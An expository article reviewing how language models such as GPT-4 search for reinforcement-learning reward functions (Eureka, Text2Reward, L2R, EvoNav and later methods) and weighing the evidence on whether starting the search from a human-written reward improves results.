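# Starting an AI Search for Reward Functions from a Human-Written One

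## How an AI system searches for a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment and takes an action, and a *reward function* returns a number. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total of those numbers. The designer uses the reward function to specify what the agent should learn, and people usually write it by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write reward functions as short programs, test them by training agents on them, and revise them in an automated loop. The people who run such a loop often already have a reward function of their own that works to some degree. Whether the loop does better starting from that function than from nothing depends on how the loop works.

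### Reward, fitness and shaping

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward-writing system on several tasks, including ShadowHand in the robotics simulator IsaacGym. In ShadowHand, a simulated five-fingered hand has to turn a cube to a target orientation, and once the cube is close enough, the simulator sets a new target. The policy takes in 211 numbers that describe the scene and outputs 20 that control the hand. The designer wants the hand to reach as many targets in a row as possible, so the natural measure of a trained policy is its number of consecutive successes. A measure of how well the finished policy performs is called a *fitness function*.

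The simplest reward would copy the fitness, giving one point when the cube reaches the target and nothing otherwise. Such a reward is *sparse*. An untrained policy moves the fingers almost at random, so the cube rarely reaches the target and nearly every attempt scores zero. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely, so it can't improve the policy when all attempts score the same. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) adds that an agent can often succeed in ways its designer would reject. For example, a simulated humanoid rewarded only for distance may run with flailing arms or roll along the ground.

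Designers respond with *shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. Faust and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which the practitioner starts with something simple such as distance travelled, trains a policy and watches what it does. The practitioner then adds a term for energy used or for how upright the torso is, or changes the weights between the terms, and trains again. For the hand and cube, one term might reward a small angle between cube and target, and another might reward keeping the fingertips near the cube. Each term is a *reward component*, and most reward functions are weighted sums of components.

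Each added shaping term can widen the gap between what training maximises and what the designer wants. If the fingertip term is too large, for example, a hand that grips the cube but never turns it can still get a lot of reward.

### The reward design problem

The designer's task has a compact mathematical form. Let *A* be the training procedure, which takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy *A(R)*, and let *F* be the fitness function. The reward design problem is to find

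R* = argmax over R of E[F(A(R))],

that is, the reward whose trained policy has the highest expected fitness. The expectation E is there because training involves chance, and the same reward can lead to a better or worse policy on a second run. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the designer can learn about *F* only by submitting a policy and reading off its score. There is no formula to differentiate and no slope to follow, and each test of a reward costs a training run.

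The reward function *R* need not resemble the fitness function *F*. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which set out the distinction between reward and fitness, used small simulated worlds to show that the two can rightly differ. In one, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each time step it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. The obvious reward function rewards the agent only for not being hungry, regardless of thirst.

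That reward was far from the best. The best one Singh and colleagues found gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive values for having eaten. The difference of 0.04 between the two negative values is in effect a penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. When a reward favored not being thirsty too strongly, the agent drank so much that it ate too seldom.

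This is because the agent lives for only 75,000 steps in this experiment, and in that time it must learn where things are and what to do with them. Water helps in every version of this world, so the reward function can encode that from the start, and the agent has to learn only the locations. In a further experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the beginning, when doing so brought no fitness, so the agent already had the skill by the time food appeared.

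The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task, so changing *A* can change which *R* is best. A reward isn't a mistake just because it differs from the fitness. A human-written reward that describes the task faithfully may still be a poor one to train on, so it has to be tested by training on it.

### Search before language models

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a coarse list, 3,240 of them in the food-and-water world and 54,000 in the world of boxes, which is feasible only when the worlds are tiny. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, scores them, and builds new programs out of the better ones. On the food-and-water task the evolved rewards beat the best one found by exhaustive search,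 and adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the evolution relatively little. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) covered the approach at full length the same year in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*. Faust and colleagues tackled harder problems by searching a smaller space. Their system, AutoRL, keeps the terms of the standard human-written reward and searches only over the weights, training up to 1,000 agents per search. On a simulated humanoid, with one of two learning algorithms, tuning the reward beat tuning the learning settings by 489 per cent, though the gains on simpler bodies were small. Ma and colleagues later described all this early work as tuning parameters inside given templates, which fits AutoRL but understates the flexibility of the genetic programming, whose rewards were free-form programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) seems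 fairer in describing a trade-off between flexible program search, which needed many evaluations, and more structured methods, which needed either someone to specify the family of rewards in advance or access to the agent's own optimisation process.

### Eureka's loop

Using a language model that can write code can avoid this trade-off, because the model can propose sensible programs from the start instead of relying on random mutation to find them. Ma and colleagues built Eureka on this idea, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the programs.

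The search starts about as close to scratch as is possible with a language model. It begins with a prompt containing a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the policy can observe. The researchers leave out any existing reward code, including the *reference reward*, the human-written reward that comes with the benchmark. The prompt also gives general advice to use only variables that exist in the code and to return each reward component by name alongside the total. It has no worked examples and no template for the task. Both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, GPT-4's knowledge cut-off, so its training data is unlikely to have covered the reference rewards well.

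From this prompt GPT-4 writes 16 *candidate rewards*, each independently of the others. It writes this many mainly so that at least one is likely to run. If each program fails to run with probability *p*, all 16 fail with probability *p*^16, which is about 1 in 65,000 when *p* is one half. In every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka then trains one policy on each working candidate using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm, with the benchmark's own settings for the task. The benchmark's developers had tuned those settings to make the human rewards work well, which if anything puts new rewards at a disadvantage. Because IsaacGym runs on graphics processors, a training run that might otherwise take days is short enough to repeat many times. Still, each candidate gets only one run, so Eureka estimates the expected fitness in the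 formula above from a single sample.

The fitness function scores the 16 policies, and the reward function whose policy scores highest becomes the parent of the next batch. The rule is greedy because Eureka drops the other 15, even though one of them might have led to a better reward function. Eureka stores the best reward function of the whole search and returns it at the end, but each new batch descends from the winner of the latest one, even if an earlier winner scored higher.

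A score alone does not show GPT-4 which parts of a reward helped and which did nothing. Eureka therefore produces a *reward reflection*, a text summary of the training run. It lists the value of every reward component at regular intervals during training, alongside the fitness score and episode length, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. Eureka also gives GPT-4 fixed advice on how to use these numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, training is failing to optimise it, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or discard it. If one component is much larger than the rest, GPT-4 should scale it down. When Ma and colleagues reduced the reflection to the fitness scores alone, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks, normalised against the human rewards, fell by 28.6 per cent, and the drop was larger on tasks with many state variables.

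GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions of the parent. It may change a number, change the mathematical form of a component or add a new component. The prompt for this step contains the original instructions and, from the history, only the last winning reward and its reflection. Ma and colleagues left out the rest because the model could handle only a limited length of text, and they report that this worked well. As a result, an early reward can influence a later one only through its descendants, and anything a revision deletes is lost unless GPT-4 happens to write it again.

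One search runs for five iterations and produces 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, for 400 candidates in all, because a greedy search can get stuck and a fresh start may lead to a better result. A single search took less than a day on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. They tested only the final reward more carefully, averaging the results of five training runs.

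Revising candidates in response to feedback seems to work better than drawing the same number all at once, mainly when the first guesses are not good enough. Ma and colleagues compared two iterations of 16 candidates with one batch of 32, and the two iterations did better on both of their benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later re-ran Eureka on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm and arranged 16 candidates in different ways, from one batch of 16 to a chain of 16 single revisions. The arrangement made little difference on seven tasks. On the other three, none of which the system already solved easily, the single batch did worst.

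### One revision in detail

Ma and colleagues print the full record of one step on ShadowHand. The winning reward of the first iteration had a single component,

rotation reward = exp(−20 × d),

where *d* measures the mismatch between the cube's orientation and the target. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and drops quickly as the mismatch grows. A policy trained on it reached a score of 9.29, meaning about nine targets in a row.

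According to the reflection, the rotation reward rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second reading and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the number of consecutive successes rose throughout. The standing advice about components that hardly change would have suggested changing the rotation term, but GPT-4 rated it mostly adequate and left it alone. It identified the uneven episode lengths as a possible sign of unsteady behaviour and added a penalty for spinning the cube too fast. The new policy scored 10.43, a gain of 12 per cent.

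The code does not quite match that explanation. The penalty is zero up to an angular speed of 5 and above that equals exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which shrinks as the speed rises. Just past the threshold it is close to 1, as large as the maximum rotation reward, but it falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and below 0.01 at 5.5, so a cube that spins much too fast is barely penalized. The term may have helped anyway by keeping the policy below the threshold, or the higher score may be partly luck, since each score comes from one training run and chance tends to inflate the best of 16 noisy scores. Either way, the loop kept the new reward because of its score, without checking whether each component does what its human or machine author intended.

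### From Eureka to the methods of 2026

Eureka's rewards beat the human-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka generated those rewards without starting from the human-written ones, but Ma and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the search began from a human-written reward. Later methods built on Eureka's cycle of proposing, training, scoring and revising, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* re-implements many of them in a common framework. By 2026 some of these methods had replaced the numerical fitness function with a model that can interpret images and judges recordings of the trained policy, while others kept a population or a search tree of candidates where Eureka keeps one. Several also begin each training run from an earlier policy, which saves computation but makes a candidate's score depend partly on earlier rewards.

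## Five ways to give the search a human reward

A person who already has a reward function can give it to an automated search in several ways, which differ mainly in what the search may change afterwards. These ways are easy to confuse because words such as "seed", "example" and "template" are used loosely in papers. In the reward design problem, the search picks *R* from a family of possible rewards. Using a human reward as a starting point or an example leaves that family as large as the programming language allows. People can also build the family from their own reward terms, which restricts the search to rewards made from those terms.

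### Replacing the first candidate

Ma and colleagues start Eureka from a human reward by replacing GPT-4's first batch of candidates with the benchmark's reference reward. The loop then runs as usual, with training followed by reward reflection and revision.

Eureka first makes two small edits to the human code. It reorganises the code to return each reward component by name, because the reflection needs those values, and removes variables that the reward calculation doesn't use. Human reward code is often harder to read than Eureka's, so GPT-4 receives a tidied version.

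The person supplies a complete reward for the task, and the search may rewrite all of it, using any variable the environment exposes. Eureka's prompt keeps only the latest winning reward, so GPT-4 revises the human code directly for only one round. Ma and colleagues report that starting from a human reward beat both ordinary Eureka and the human reward on the tasks they chose.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does not provide a second test of starting from a human-written reward. It withholds the reference reward from the model, and none of the 30 design choices it tests is starting from a human-written one.

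### Seeding a population

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, search for rewards for a robot that has to reach a goal through a crowd of moving people. Their search begins with a seed function that adapts earlier human work. They derived it from CrowdNav++, an earlier navigation method and one of their baselines, and simplified it, choosing clarity and generality over performance. The seed has a large bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and a shaping term such as the negative distance to the goal.

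In EvoNav, a language model then perturbs this template to produce a population of candidates, which compete with each other. It does this before any policy has been trained on the template, whereas in Eureka's human start, GPT-4 gets the results of training a policy on the human reward before it revises anything.

In the first round, Zhao and colleagues compare candidate rewards without training any policies. They rank recorded robot trajectories by a fixed rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. They also rank the trajectories by the total reward each candidate would have given them, and the candidate's score is the correlation between the two rankings. The model uses these scores to mutate rewards, merge pairs of good ones, and occasionally start a new one. Later stages train small policies and finally full ones. The search can change everything about the seed except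 its interface, which takes the current state and returns one number.

In the test with randomised human behaviour, EvoNav's policies reached the goal in 93.2 per cent of runs, against 89.4 per cent for CrowdNav++ and 86.7 per cent for Eureka. Eureka, which in its standard form has no human reward to start from, did worse than the hand-designed CrowdNav++, but CARD, another language-model method that normally starts from scratch, did better, at 91.4 per cent. Besides the seed, EvoNav differs from Eureka in its population, its low-compute first screen and its staged training. The main comparison doesn't include EvoNav with a different seed or with none, so we can't tell from it how much the seed contributed.

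### Showing a reward from another task

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 an expert's reward for a different task as a worked example. They call this setting few-shot, and the setting without an example zero-shot. For each new task, their system searches a library of task instructions paired with verified reward code and adds the pair with the most similar instruction to the prompt. The researchers first remove the new task's own expert reward from the library so that GPT-4 can't copy it. GPT-4 can write any reward for the new task.

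Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, ten from the benchmark Meta-World and seven from ManiSkill2. The generated rewards did about as well as the expert ones or better on 13 of them. For ManiSkill2, the researchers compared zero-shot and few-shot success-rate curves, each averaged over five training runs. Few-shot did markedly better on two of the six tasks that were not fully solvable, but zero-shot did better on turning a faucet and opening a cabinet door.

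The reward code they print helps to explain both outcomes. In Lift Cube, a robot arm has to pick up a cube and raise it by 0.2 metres. The core of the zero-shot reward is a plain sum,

−0.4 × (distance from gripper to cube) + 0.2 × (1 if grasped) − 0.4 × (height error),

with a few small extra terms. The few-shot reward works in stages. It rewards the gripper for approaching, adds 1 for a grasp, and rewards lifting only once the gripper holds the cube. Xie and colleagues consider the staged form more effective. The zero-shot prompt already advised GPT-4 that a staged reward in nested if-else statements could make training more stable, yet GPT-4 wrote a sum anyway. The example had an effect that the written advice did not.

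The language model also seems to have copied numbers from the example. The expert reward for Lift Cube gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp. The expert reward for Pick Cube, a similar task in which the arm carries the cube to a target position, gives 5 and 1. The few-shot rewards swap these values, giving 5 and 1 for Lift Cube and 2.25 and 0.25 for Pick Cube. Most likely, each task's expert reward served as the example for the other. Xie and colleagues noticed that the few-shot weights for Pick Cube differ from the expert's and took this as a sign that language models can tune such numbers, but copying explains the difference better. The swapped numbers did no harm, and the few-shot reward for Pick Cube outperformed the expert one.

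Copying probably did do harm on the faucet task. The few-shot reward gives credit for turning the handle only while the gripper is grasping it, just as the expert reward for Pick Cube gives credit for moving the cube only while the gripper holds it. A gripper has to hold a cube to carry it, but it can turn a faucet by pushing the handle from one side. The zero-shot reward gives credit for rotation with or without a grasp, and Xie and colleagues attribute its advantage to the one-sided pushes this allows. On the cabinet door, learning was slower because the few-shot reward left out a term for the door's change in position.

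All this concerns first drafts, because in these runs Text2Reward wrote a reward, fixed any code that crashed, and stopped. It has a separate mode in which people comment on the result. A search could have trained a policy on the faucet reward and, if the policy did poorly, dropped the grasping condition.

### Fixing the building blocks

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built a system, L2R, that lets people command a robot in plain language. L2R uses GPT-4 twice. In the first step GPT-4 fills in the blanks of a template that describes a motion, such as the height of the torso in metres or the direction the robot should face. In the second it turns the completed description into calls to functions that people wrote in advance. The result is always a reward of the form

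R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ)).

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, and rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target ψᵢ. The function nᵢ turns that gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the term's weight. For the height of the torso *h*, the gap is h − ψ. The list of terms for a four-legged robot covers the torso's position, orientation and speed, and each foot's position. GPT-4 sets the targets and can switch a term off by giving it zero weight. Yu and colleagues instruct it not to invent functions. L2R then plans the robot's actions in real time to maximise the reward, instead of training a policy.

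The restriction has benefits. Across 17 tasks for two simulated robots, L2R reliably handled 90 per cent, against 50 per cent for a baseline in which GPT-4 called ready-made movement skills. The template explains part of this success. When Yu and colleagues removed it and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out a term for bringing the hand to the handle. The template for the robot hand opens with a line about what the palm should approach, so a person had already thought of that step. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that constraining the reward makes the system more stable but less flexible. For example, L2R couldn't express a reward that changes over time.

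### Fixing the terms and searching the weights

In AutoRL, a system by Faust and colleagues, the reward is R = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ(s, a). People write every term rᵢ, and an optimiser that uses no language model chooses the weights wᵢ.

Weights can matter a lot, as AutoRL's large gain on a simulated humanoid suggests, and a weight near zero can cancel a bad term. But weights can't add a term that the person left out or fix one with the wrong shape. For example, a weight on ShadowHand's rotation reward, exp(−20 × d), would multiply the whole expression without changing the 20, which determines how close the cube must be to the target before the reward becomes noticeable.

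| Arrangement | What the person supplies | What the search may change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate (Eureka with a human start) | A complete reward for the task | The whole reward | The variables the environment exposes |
| Population seed (EvoNav) | A simplified reward for the task | The whole reward | The function's input and output |
| Worked example (few-shot Text2Reward) | An expert reward for a related task | Everything, since the model writes new code | The variables and functions the environment provides |
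| Building blocks (L2R) | A set of terms and a motion template | Which terms to use and their targets | The formula of a term, or the set of terms on offer |
| Weights (AutoRL) | The full list of terms | The weight of each term | The terms themselves |

### L2R against Eureka

Ma and colleagues used L2R as a baseline for Eureka and gave it an advantage by modeling its building blocks on the terms of the human reward in each environment. They used the original L2R formulas in the few cases where the human reward didn't fit the L2R style. Each of the nine IsaacGym tasks had its own template and functions. The other benchmark, Dexterity, has 20 tasks in which two simulated hands handle objects, and these tasks shared one template and set of functions. The main shared functions give a reward when two named things are close together, far apart or similarly oriented. All terms had equal weight.

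L2R produced 16 rewards in each of five independent runs, the same number Eureka produces in the first iteration of each of its five runs. Both methods used GPT-4, and every final reward went through the same training procedure.

L2R did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart and observes only four numbers, but it did much worse on tasks with many variables. It also did worse than the rewards from Eureka's first iteration, which GPT-4 wrote without any feedback. Eureka's later revisions therefore can't explain the gap, and neither can the number of rewards tried.

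Two of the L2R rewards that Ma and colleagues print suggest what went wrong. One is for a simulated humanoid that should run as fast as possible. GPT-4 set a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and an angle of zero to the target. The speed term is −|speed − 3.6|, so running faster than 3.6 lowers the reward. This reward scored 0.0 on a scale where 0 means no better than training directly on the fitness function and 1 means as good as the human reward.

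The other reward is for pouring from a kettle into a bucket. It adds up six distances, and it succeeded 7 per cent of the time. One term pulls the kettle's handle towards the bucket's handle and another pulls the kettle's spout towards the same point, although they can't both be there. The terms had equal weights, so GPT-4 couldn't prioritise the spout, and none of the available functions let it delay a term until the hands had a grip.

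Eureka has no such limits. In Ma and colleagues' ShadowHand example, GPT-4 raised the constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30, replaced a raw distance with a capped exponential, and added a term for how fast the cube spins. L2R could have made none of these changes, because its functions for that task cover only distance and orientation.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They adapted the L2R prompt to reinforcement learning and found that it worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, where it did about as well as zero-shot Text2Reward. It worked poorly with objects such as an office chair, because it treats an object as a single point and the task depends on the shape of the object's surface.

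The gap between L2R and Eureka may overstate how much a fixed vocabulary lowers performance. L2R used the human designers' reward terms but weighted them equally, which discarded the designers' tuning. Ma and colleagues also built this version of L2R themselves, and they concede that its performance depends heavily on how much manual engineering goes into it. The original L2R was designed for one robot doing many tasks and used a planner instead of a trained policy.

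Even at face value, the result is not an argument against starting from a human reward. In L2R, GPT-4 had something close to the human terms but couldn't change them. If it had received the same terms as a first candidate in Eureka, it could have changed them in the first revision. When the best reward in a restricted family is poor, more search within that family can't find a good one, whereas a starting reward doesn't rule out any other reward. A starting reward could still do harm by keeping a short search close to a bad design, but L2R has no starting design, so its failures are not evidence of that effect. Testing for that effect requires two searches with the same freedom to edit but different first candidates, which is how Ma and colleagues set up their experiment with human rewards.

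## The direct test: Eureka with and without a human starting reward

Ma and colleagues ran Eureka with and without a human starting reward on several tasks from Dexterity, the benchmark with two simulated hands. In their main experiment, Eureka had matched or beaten the human reward on 15 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. For this smaller experiment, they chose tasks that varied in how well the human reward did against Eureka's, so the starting rewards ranged from good to poor.

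In the seeded search, a tidied copy of the human reward replaced GPT-4's first batch of candidates. This search beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task shown. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka's ability to improve a reward is "largely independent of the quality of the base reward". They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less skilled at building rewards from them.

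Part of this result follows from how the search works. Eureka returns the best reward it has seen, so a search that starts from the human reward can hardly finish below it, except through noise in the scores. To beat the human reward, the search needs only one better revision among dozens. On tasks where the human reward was already better than Eureka's, starting from it also puts the search ahead of ordinary Eureka.

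The tasks with a poor human reward are therefore more informative. On these tasks, the seeded search replaced the first batch of 16 GPT-4 candidates with a single human reward that was worse than what Eureka could find alone, yet it still outperformed the unseeded search. This is evidence that the human reward contributed something the search would otherwise have lacked.

The claim of independence is harder to support. A seeded search could win on every task and still score much higher when it starts from a good reward than from a bad one. To test for independence, the researchers would have had to start the search from several rewards of different quality on the same task.

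### Kettle

Ma and colleagues print two examples of the first revision in full. The first is for Kettle, the pouring task from the L2R comparison, in which one hand should hold the kettle and the other the bucket. The fitness function counts a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, without checking whether any water lands there.

The human reward is

reward = 1 + bonus − *r* − *l*.

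Here *r* is the total distance from the five fingertips of the right hand to the kettle's handle, and *l* is the same total for the left hand and the bucket's handle. The bonus is 0.5 − 2*d* when *r* and *l* are both below 0.7, and zero otherwise, where *d* is the distance from the spout to the bucket's handle. The sensible idea behind this is to get hold of both objects first and then bring the spout to the bucket.

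In the training log, *r* settled at about 0.4 and *l* at about 0.85, so the left hand was usually too far from the bucket's handle for the bonus to apply. The bonus averaged 0.03, and the success rate never rose above 0.01.

A flaw in the formula also helps to explain this. The bonus is negative when the spout is more than 0.25 from the bucket, so a policy that grasps both objects too early loses reward. At a distance of 0.3, for example, it loses 0.1. This seems to have happened during training, because the average bonus was below zero at three of the ten readings.

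GPT-4 changed the reward to

reward = 5 × bonus − 3 × (1 − exp(−0.1 × *r*)) − 2 × (1 − exp(−0.1 × *l*)),

and raised the bonus itself to 1 − 2*d*. The condition on *r* and *l* stayed the same.

| | Human reward | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty at hand distances of 0.4 and 0.85 | 1.25 | about 0.28 |
| Largest possible bonus | 0.5 | 5 |
| Bonus with both hands close and the spout 0.3 away | −0.1 | 2 |
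| Success rate | 0.11 | 0.91 |

The revision rewards the pouring position far more than a closer grip. Once both hands are close, moving the spout 0.1 nearer to the bucket now earns about 35 times as much as moving one right fingertip 0.1 nearer to the kettle's handle, up from twice as much. The revision also moves the point where the bonus turns negative from 0.25 to 0.5, so taking hold of both objects raises the reward much earlier.

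GPT-4's explanation covers only some of this. It wrote that the bonus was small and that success was always near zero, and it proposed to rescale the distances, "slightly adjust" the bonus and add weights. It didn't mention that the bonus could be negative. It also didn't follow Eureka's standing advice to rewrite the whole reward when success stays near zero. The new reward uses the same 13 positions (two handles, the spout and ten fingertips), distances and threshold of 0.7 as the human one. Only the numbers and the shape of the hand penalties changed.

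The reported success rate of the human reward is 0.11, but its training log peaks at 0.01. This is probably because the log covers one training run, as for every reward inside Eureka's loop, while Ma and colleagues average the scores of finished methods over five runs. An average of 0.11 would require at least one run that did much better than the logged one. If so, the human reward is better than its log suggests, and GPT-4 revised it based on an unlucky run. The 0.91 may also come from a single run, and it is somewhat inflated because it belongs to the best of up to 16 revisions, but a rise of 0.8 is hard to attribute to noise.

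### CatchUnderarm

In the second example, two hands with their palms up have to pass an object from one to the other. A success means that the object is within 0.03 of its target position. The human reward also depends on the object's orientation. With *d* for the distance to the target position and *r* for the angle between the object's orientation and the target orientation, in radians, it is

reward = exp(−10*d* − 0.2*r*).

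During training, the average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.21, while the average angle stayed between 2.16 and 2.27 radians. A random orientation is on average about 2.21 radians from any target, so the policy seems to have had no control over the orientation.

GPT-4 noticed that the angle hardly changed. Following the standing advice for such components, it proposed to make the reward more sensitive to rotation and to leave the distance term as it was. The code does neither of these things. The new reward is

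reward = exp(−12.5*d* − 0.1*r*),

which halves the weight on the angle and raises the weight on the distance by a quarter. Under the human reward, one radian of misalignment cost as much as 0.02 of extra distance, and under the new one it costs as much as 0.008.

The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. The change probably helped because it did the opposite of what GPT-4 had described. The fitness function tests only the distance, so improving the orientation can't raise the score. If the angle stays the same, reducing the distance from the average of 0.21 to the required 0.03 multiplies the human reward by about 6 and the revised one by about 9.5.

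The next reflection would not have exposed the mistake, because GPT-4's code still returns the raw distance and angle as its two components. The log would show the same angle whatever its weight in the reward. Both versions also confusingly call the angle a "rotation reward", although a larger angle means less reward.

This example is weaker evidence of improvement than Kettle. In the logged run, success with the human reward peaked at 0.33 and fell to 0.03 by the last reading, although GPT-4 described it as improving over time. Eureka scores a policy by its best checkpoint, so the drop didn't lower its score. When success varies this much within one run, the best of up to 16 revisions could look considerably better than the human reward partly by chance.

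The example also gives a reason to doubt that the human reward was simply a poor one. Its author seems to have wanted the object to arrive in a particular orientation, but neither the task description nor the fitness function includes that goal. By the author's standard, a reward that gives less weight to orientation may be worse.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Both examples compare a human reward with its first revision. Neither shows what ordinary Eureka would have found with the same number of training runs, and it isn't clear that the full experiment gave both searches the same number. An ordinary search tests 80 candidates over five iterations. If the human reward replaces the first iteration, the seeded search tests only 65 candidates (the human reward and 64 revisions), which makes its win more impressive. If the human reward comes before five full iterations, the seeded search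 tests 81. Ma and colleagues describe the human reward as a replacement for the first iteration, which suggests 65, but they also once call it "Iteration 0".

Neither count includes the work that went into the human reward. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote these rewards, and they probably tried several versions first. The original code for PushBlock, another Dexterity task, still contains commented-out formulas for the total reward and a penalty on large actions that the code calculates but never uses. The comparison is fair for someone who already has a reward, since that work is done, but not for someone deciding whether to write one before starting a search. That person could put the time into more search instead.

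The training settings, which the benchmark's developers had tuned to the human rewards, may also have favoured the seeded search. Ma and colleagues suspect that this tuning is why training on Eureka's rewards was less smooth. A revision that keeps the human reward's general form, as both printed examples do, is more likely to suit those settings than a reward written from scratch. People with a working reward often have training settings that match it, so this advantage may carry over to real projects. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of matching settings from the benefit of the reward itself.

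The fitness function used to select the winner in each iteration also provides the final score. Averaging that score over five training runs removes most of the luck, but doesn't help if the fitness function leaves out something the designer cares about. On Kettle, for example, a policy that holds the spout beside the bucket without tilting the kettle would count as a success. A search that fits the fitness function more closely than the human reward did will score higher whether or not the function leaves something out.

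The experiment also used only one language model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and human code that the researchers had cleaned up. Raw code like PushBlock's might produce different results, because its old formulas could confuse the model or help it by showing what people had already tried. The experiment does not show that it matters who wrote the starting reward. A machine-written reward with the same score might have worked just as well, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

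I think the result is good evidence that GPT-4 in Eureka could use these human rewards, including poor ones, but weak evidence about how large the benefit is or whether it extends to other systems.

### Later searches

Later work does not seem to have repeated the comparison, although a test in the appendix of a robotics paper would be easy to miss. Researchers have mostly used human rewards as baselines to beat. Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2025) evolved a population of rewards in *REvolve* and ranked the resulting policies by human preference. In their reported results, an expert-designed reward came last, behind Eureka and two versions of their own method. None of the four was a search that started from the expert's reward. The ablations in *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree, vary the search method, the kinds of revision and the model's reasoning steps.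 Four other extensions of Eureka (DrEureka, ROSKA, R* and LaRes) change how the search trains policies or combines rewards, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, but any of them could include a run seeded with a human reward as a side experiment.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, make their first iteration deliberately broad instead of starting from a single reward, because they don't want to confine the search to a narrow region too early. The system then keeps a pool of the five best rewards and gives the language model three roles: exploring new designs, cautiously refining the best one and combining good ones. The worry about narrowness is reasonable, but they didn't test it by putting a human reward into the first iteration.

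Their results do show where such a test would be useful. With Qwen3-Max as the language model for every method, ordinary Eureka averaged 4.9 consecutive successes on ShadowHand, against 6.9 for the human reward, with a large spread between runs. Their own method reached 9.0. On a task like this, a search from scratch can end up below the human reward, while a search seeded with that reward would at least start at its level.

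Newer models may have reduced the need for a human start on other tasks. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) used the language model MiniMax-M2.7 to run six automated searches on ten Dexterity tasks, with 128 candidates each. On Kettle, all six reached success rates between 0.96 and 1.00, with Eureka at 0.97. On CatchUnderarm, they ranged from 0.30 to 0.85, with Eureka at 0.68. The 2023 search seeded with a human reward reached 0.91 on Kettle and 0.64 on CatchUnderarm after one revision.

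These numbers are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues report the best score found during each search, which favours lucky runs, and their searches used a newer model and many more candidates than one round of revision. Even so, it is doubtful that a human start would still raise the final score on Kettle, because the scores there leave almost no room for improvement. It might still save training runs, since the first round of the seeded search needed only the human reward and up to 16 revisions.

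The case for a human start looks better with a weak model. When Li and colleagues ran their own system with a model that lacked built-in reasoning, it used up its budget on most tasks without finding a reward that trained a successful policy or outperformed the reference reward. A search that started from the reference reward would still have had that reward to use.

*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) also provides some indirect evidence on bad starting points. It describes a system that adjusts the weights of a reward with several aims, one of which is to save energy. In one test, the researchers took weights that a language model had proposed and made the energy penalty 500 times too large. The search took larger and larger steps to correct it, then smaller ones as the results improved, and needed 5.2 rounds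 on average. *ERFSL* (2026), a short paper on the same system, reports the same figure. So a search can recover from a very bad start when the problem is a single wrong weight. The test doesn't cover wrong terms or a wrong structure, which a person's reward can also have.

### What BIRD tests and leaves out

BIRD, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced in October 2026, is probably the best current benchmark for a new seeded comparison. It implements 14 published methods as settings of one shared program, so methods that make the same choice run the same code. Researchers can therefore change one choice while keeping the rest fixed.

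The researchers compared six of the published methods on 21 simulated tasks. Ten come from Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and pushing objects, and five from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Another four come from Assistax, where a robot arm helps a person with tasks such as eating, and two from HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls. Each search ran for five iterations of eight candidates and so trained 40 policies, except for CARD, which wrote one reward at a time and trained only four. The researchers repeated each search ten times on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times on the other two benchmarks. Within each benchmark, all methods used the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training per policy, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, which makes this much closer to a matched comparison than the 2023 experiment.

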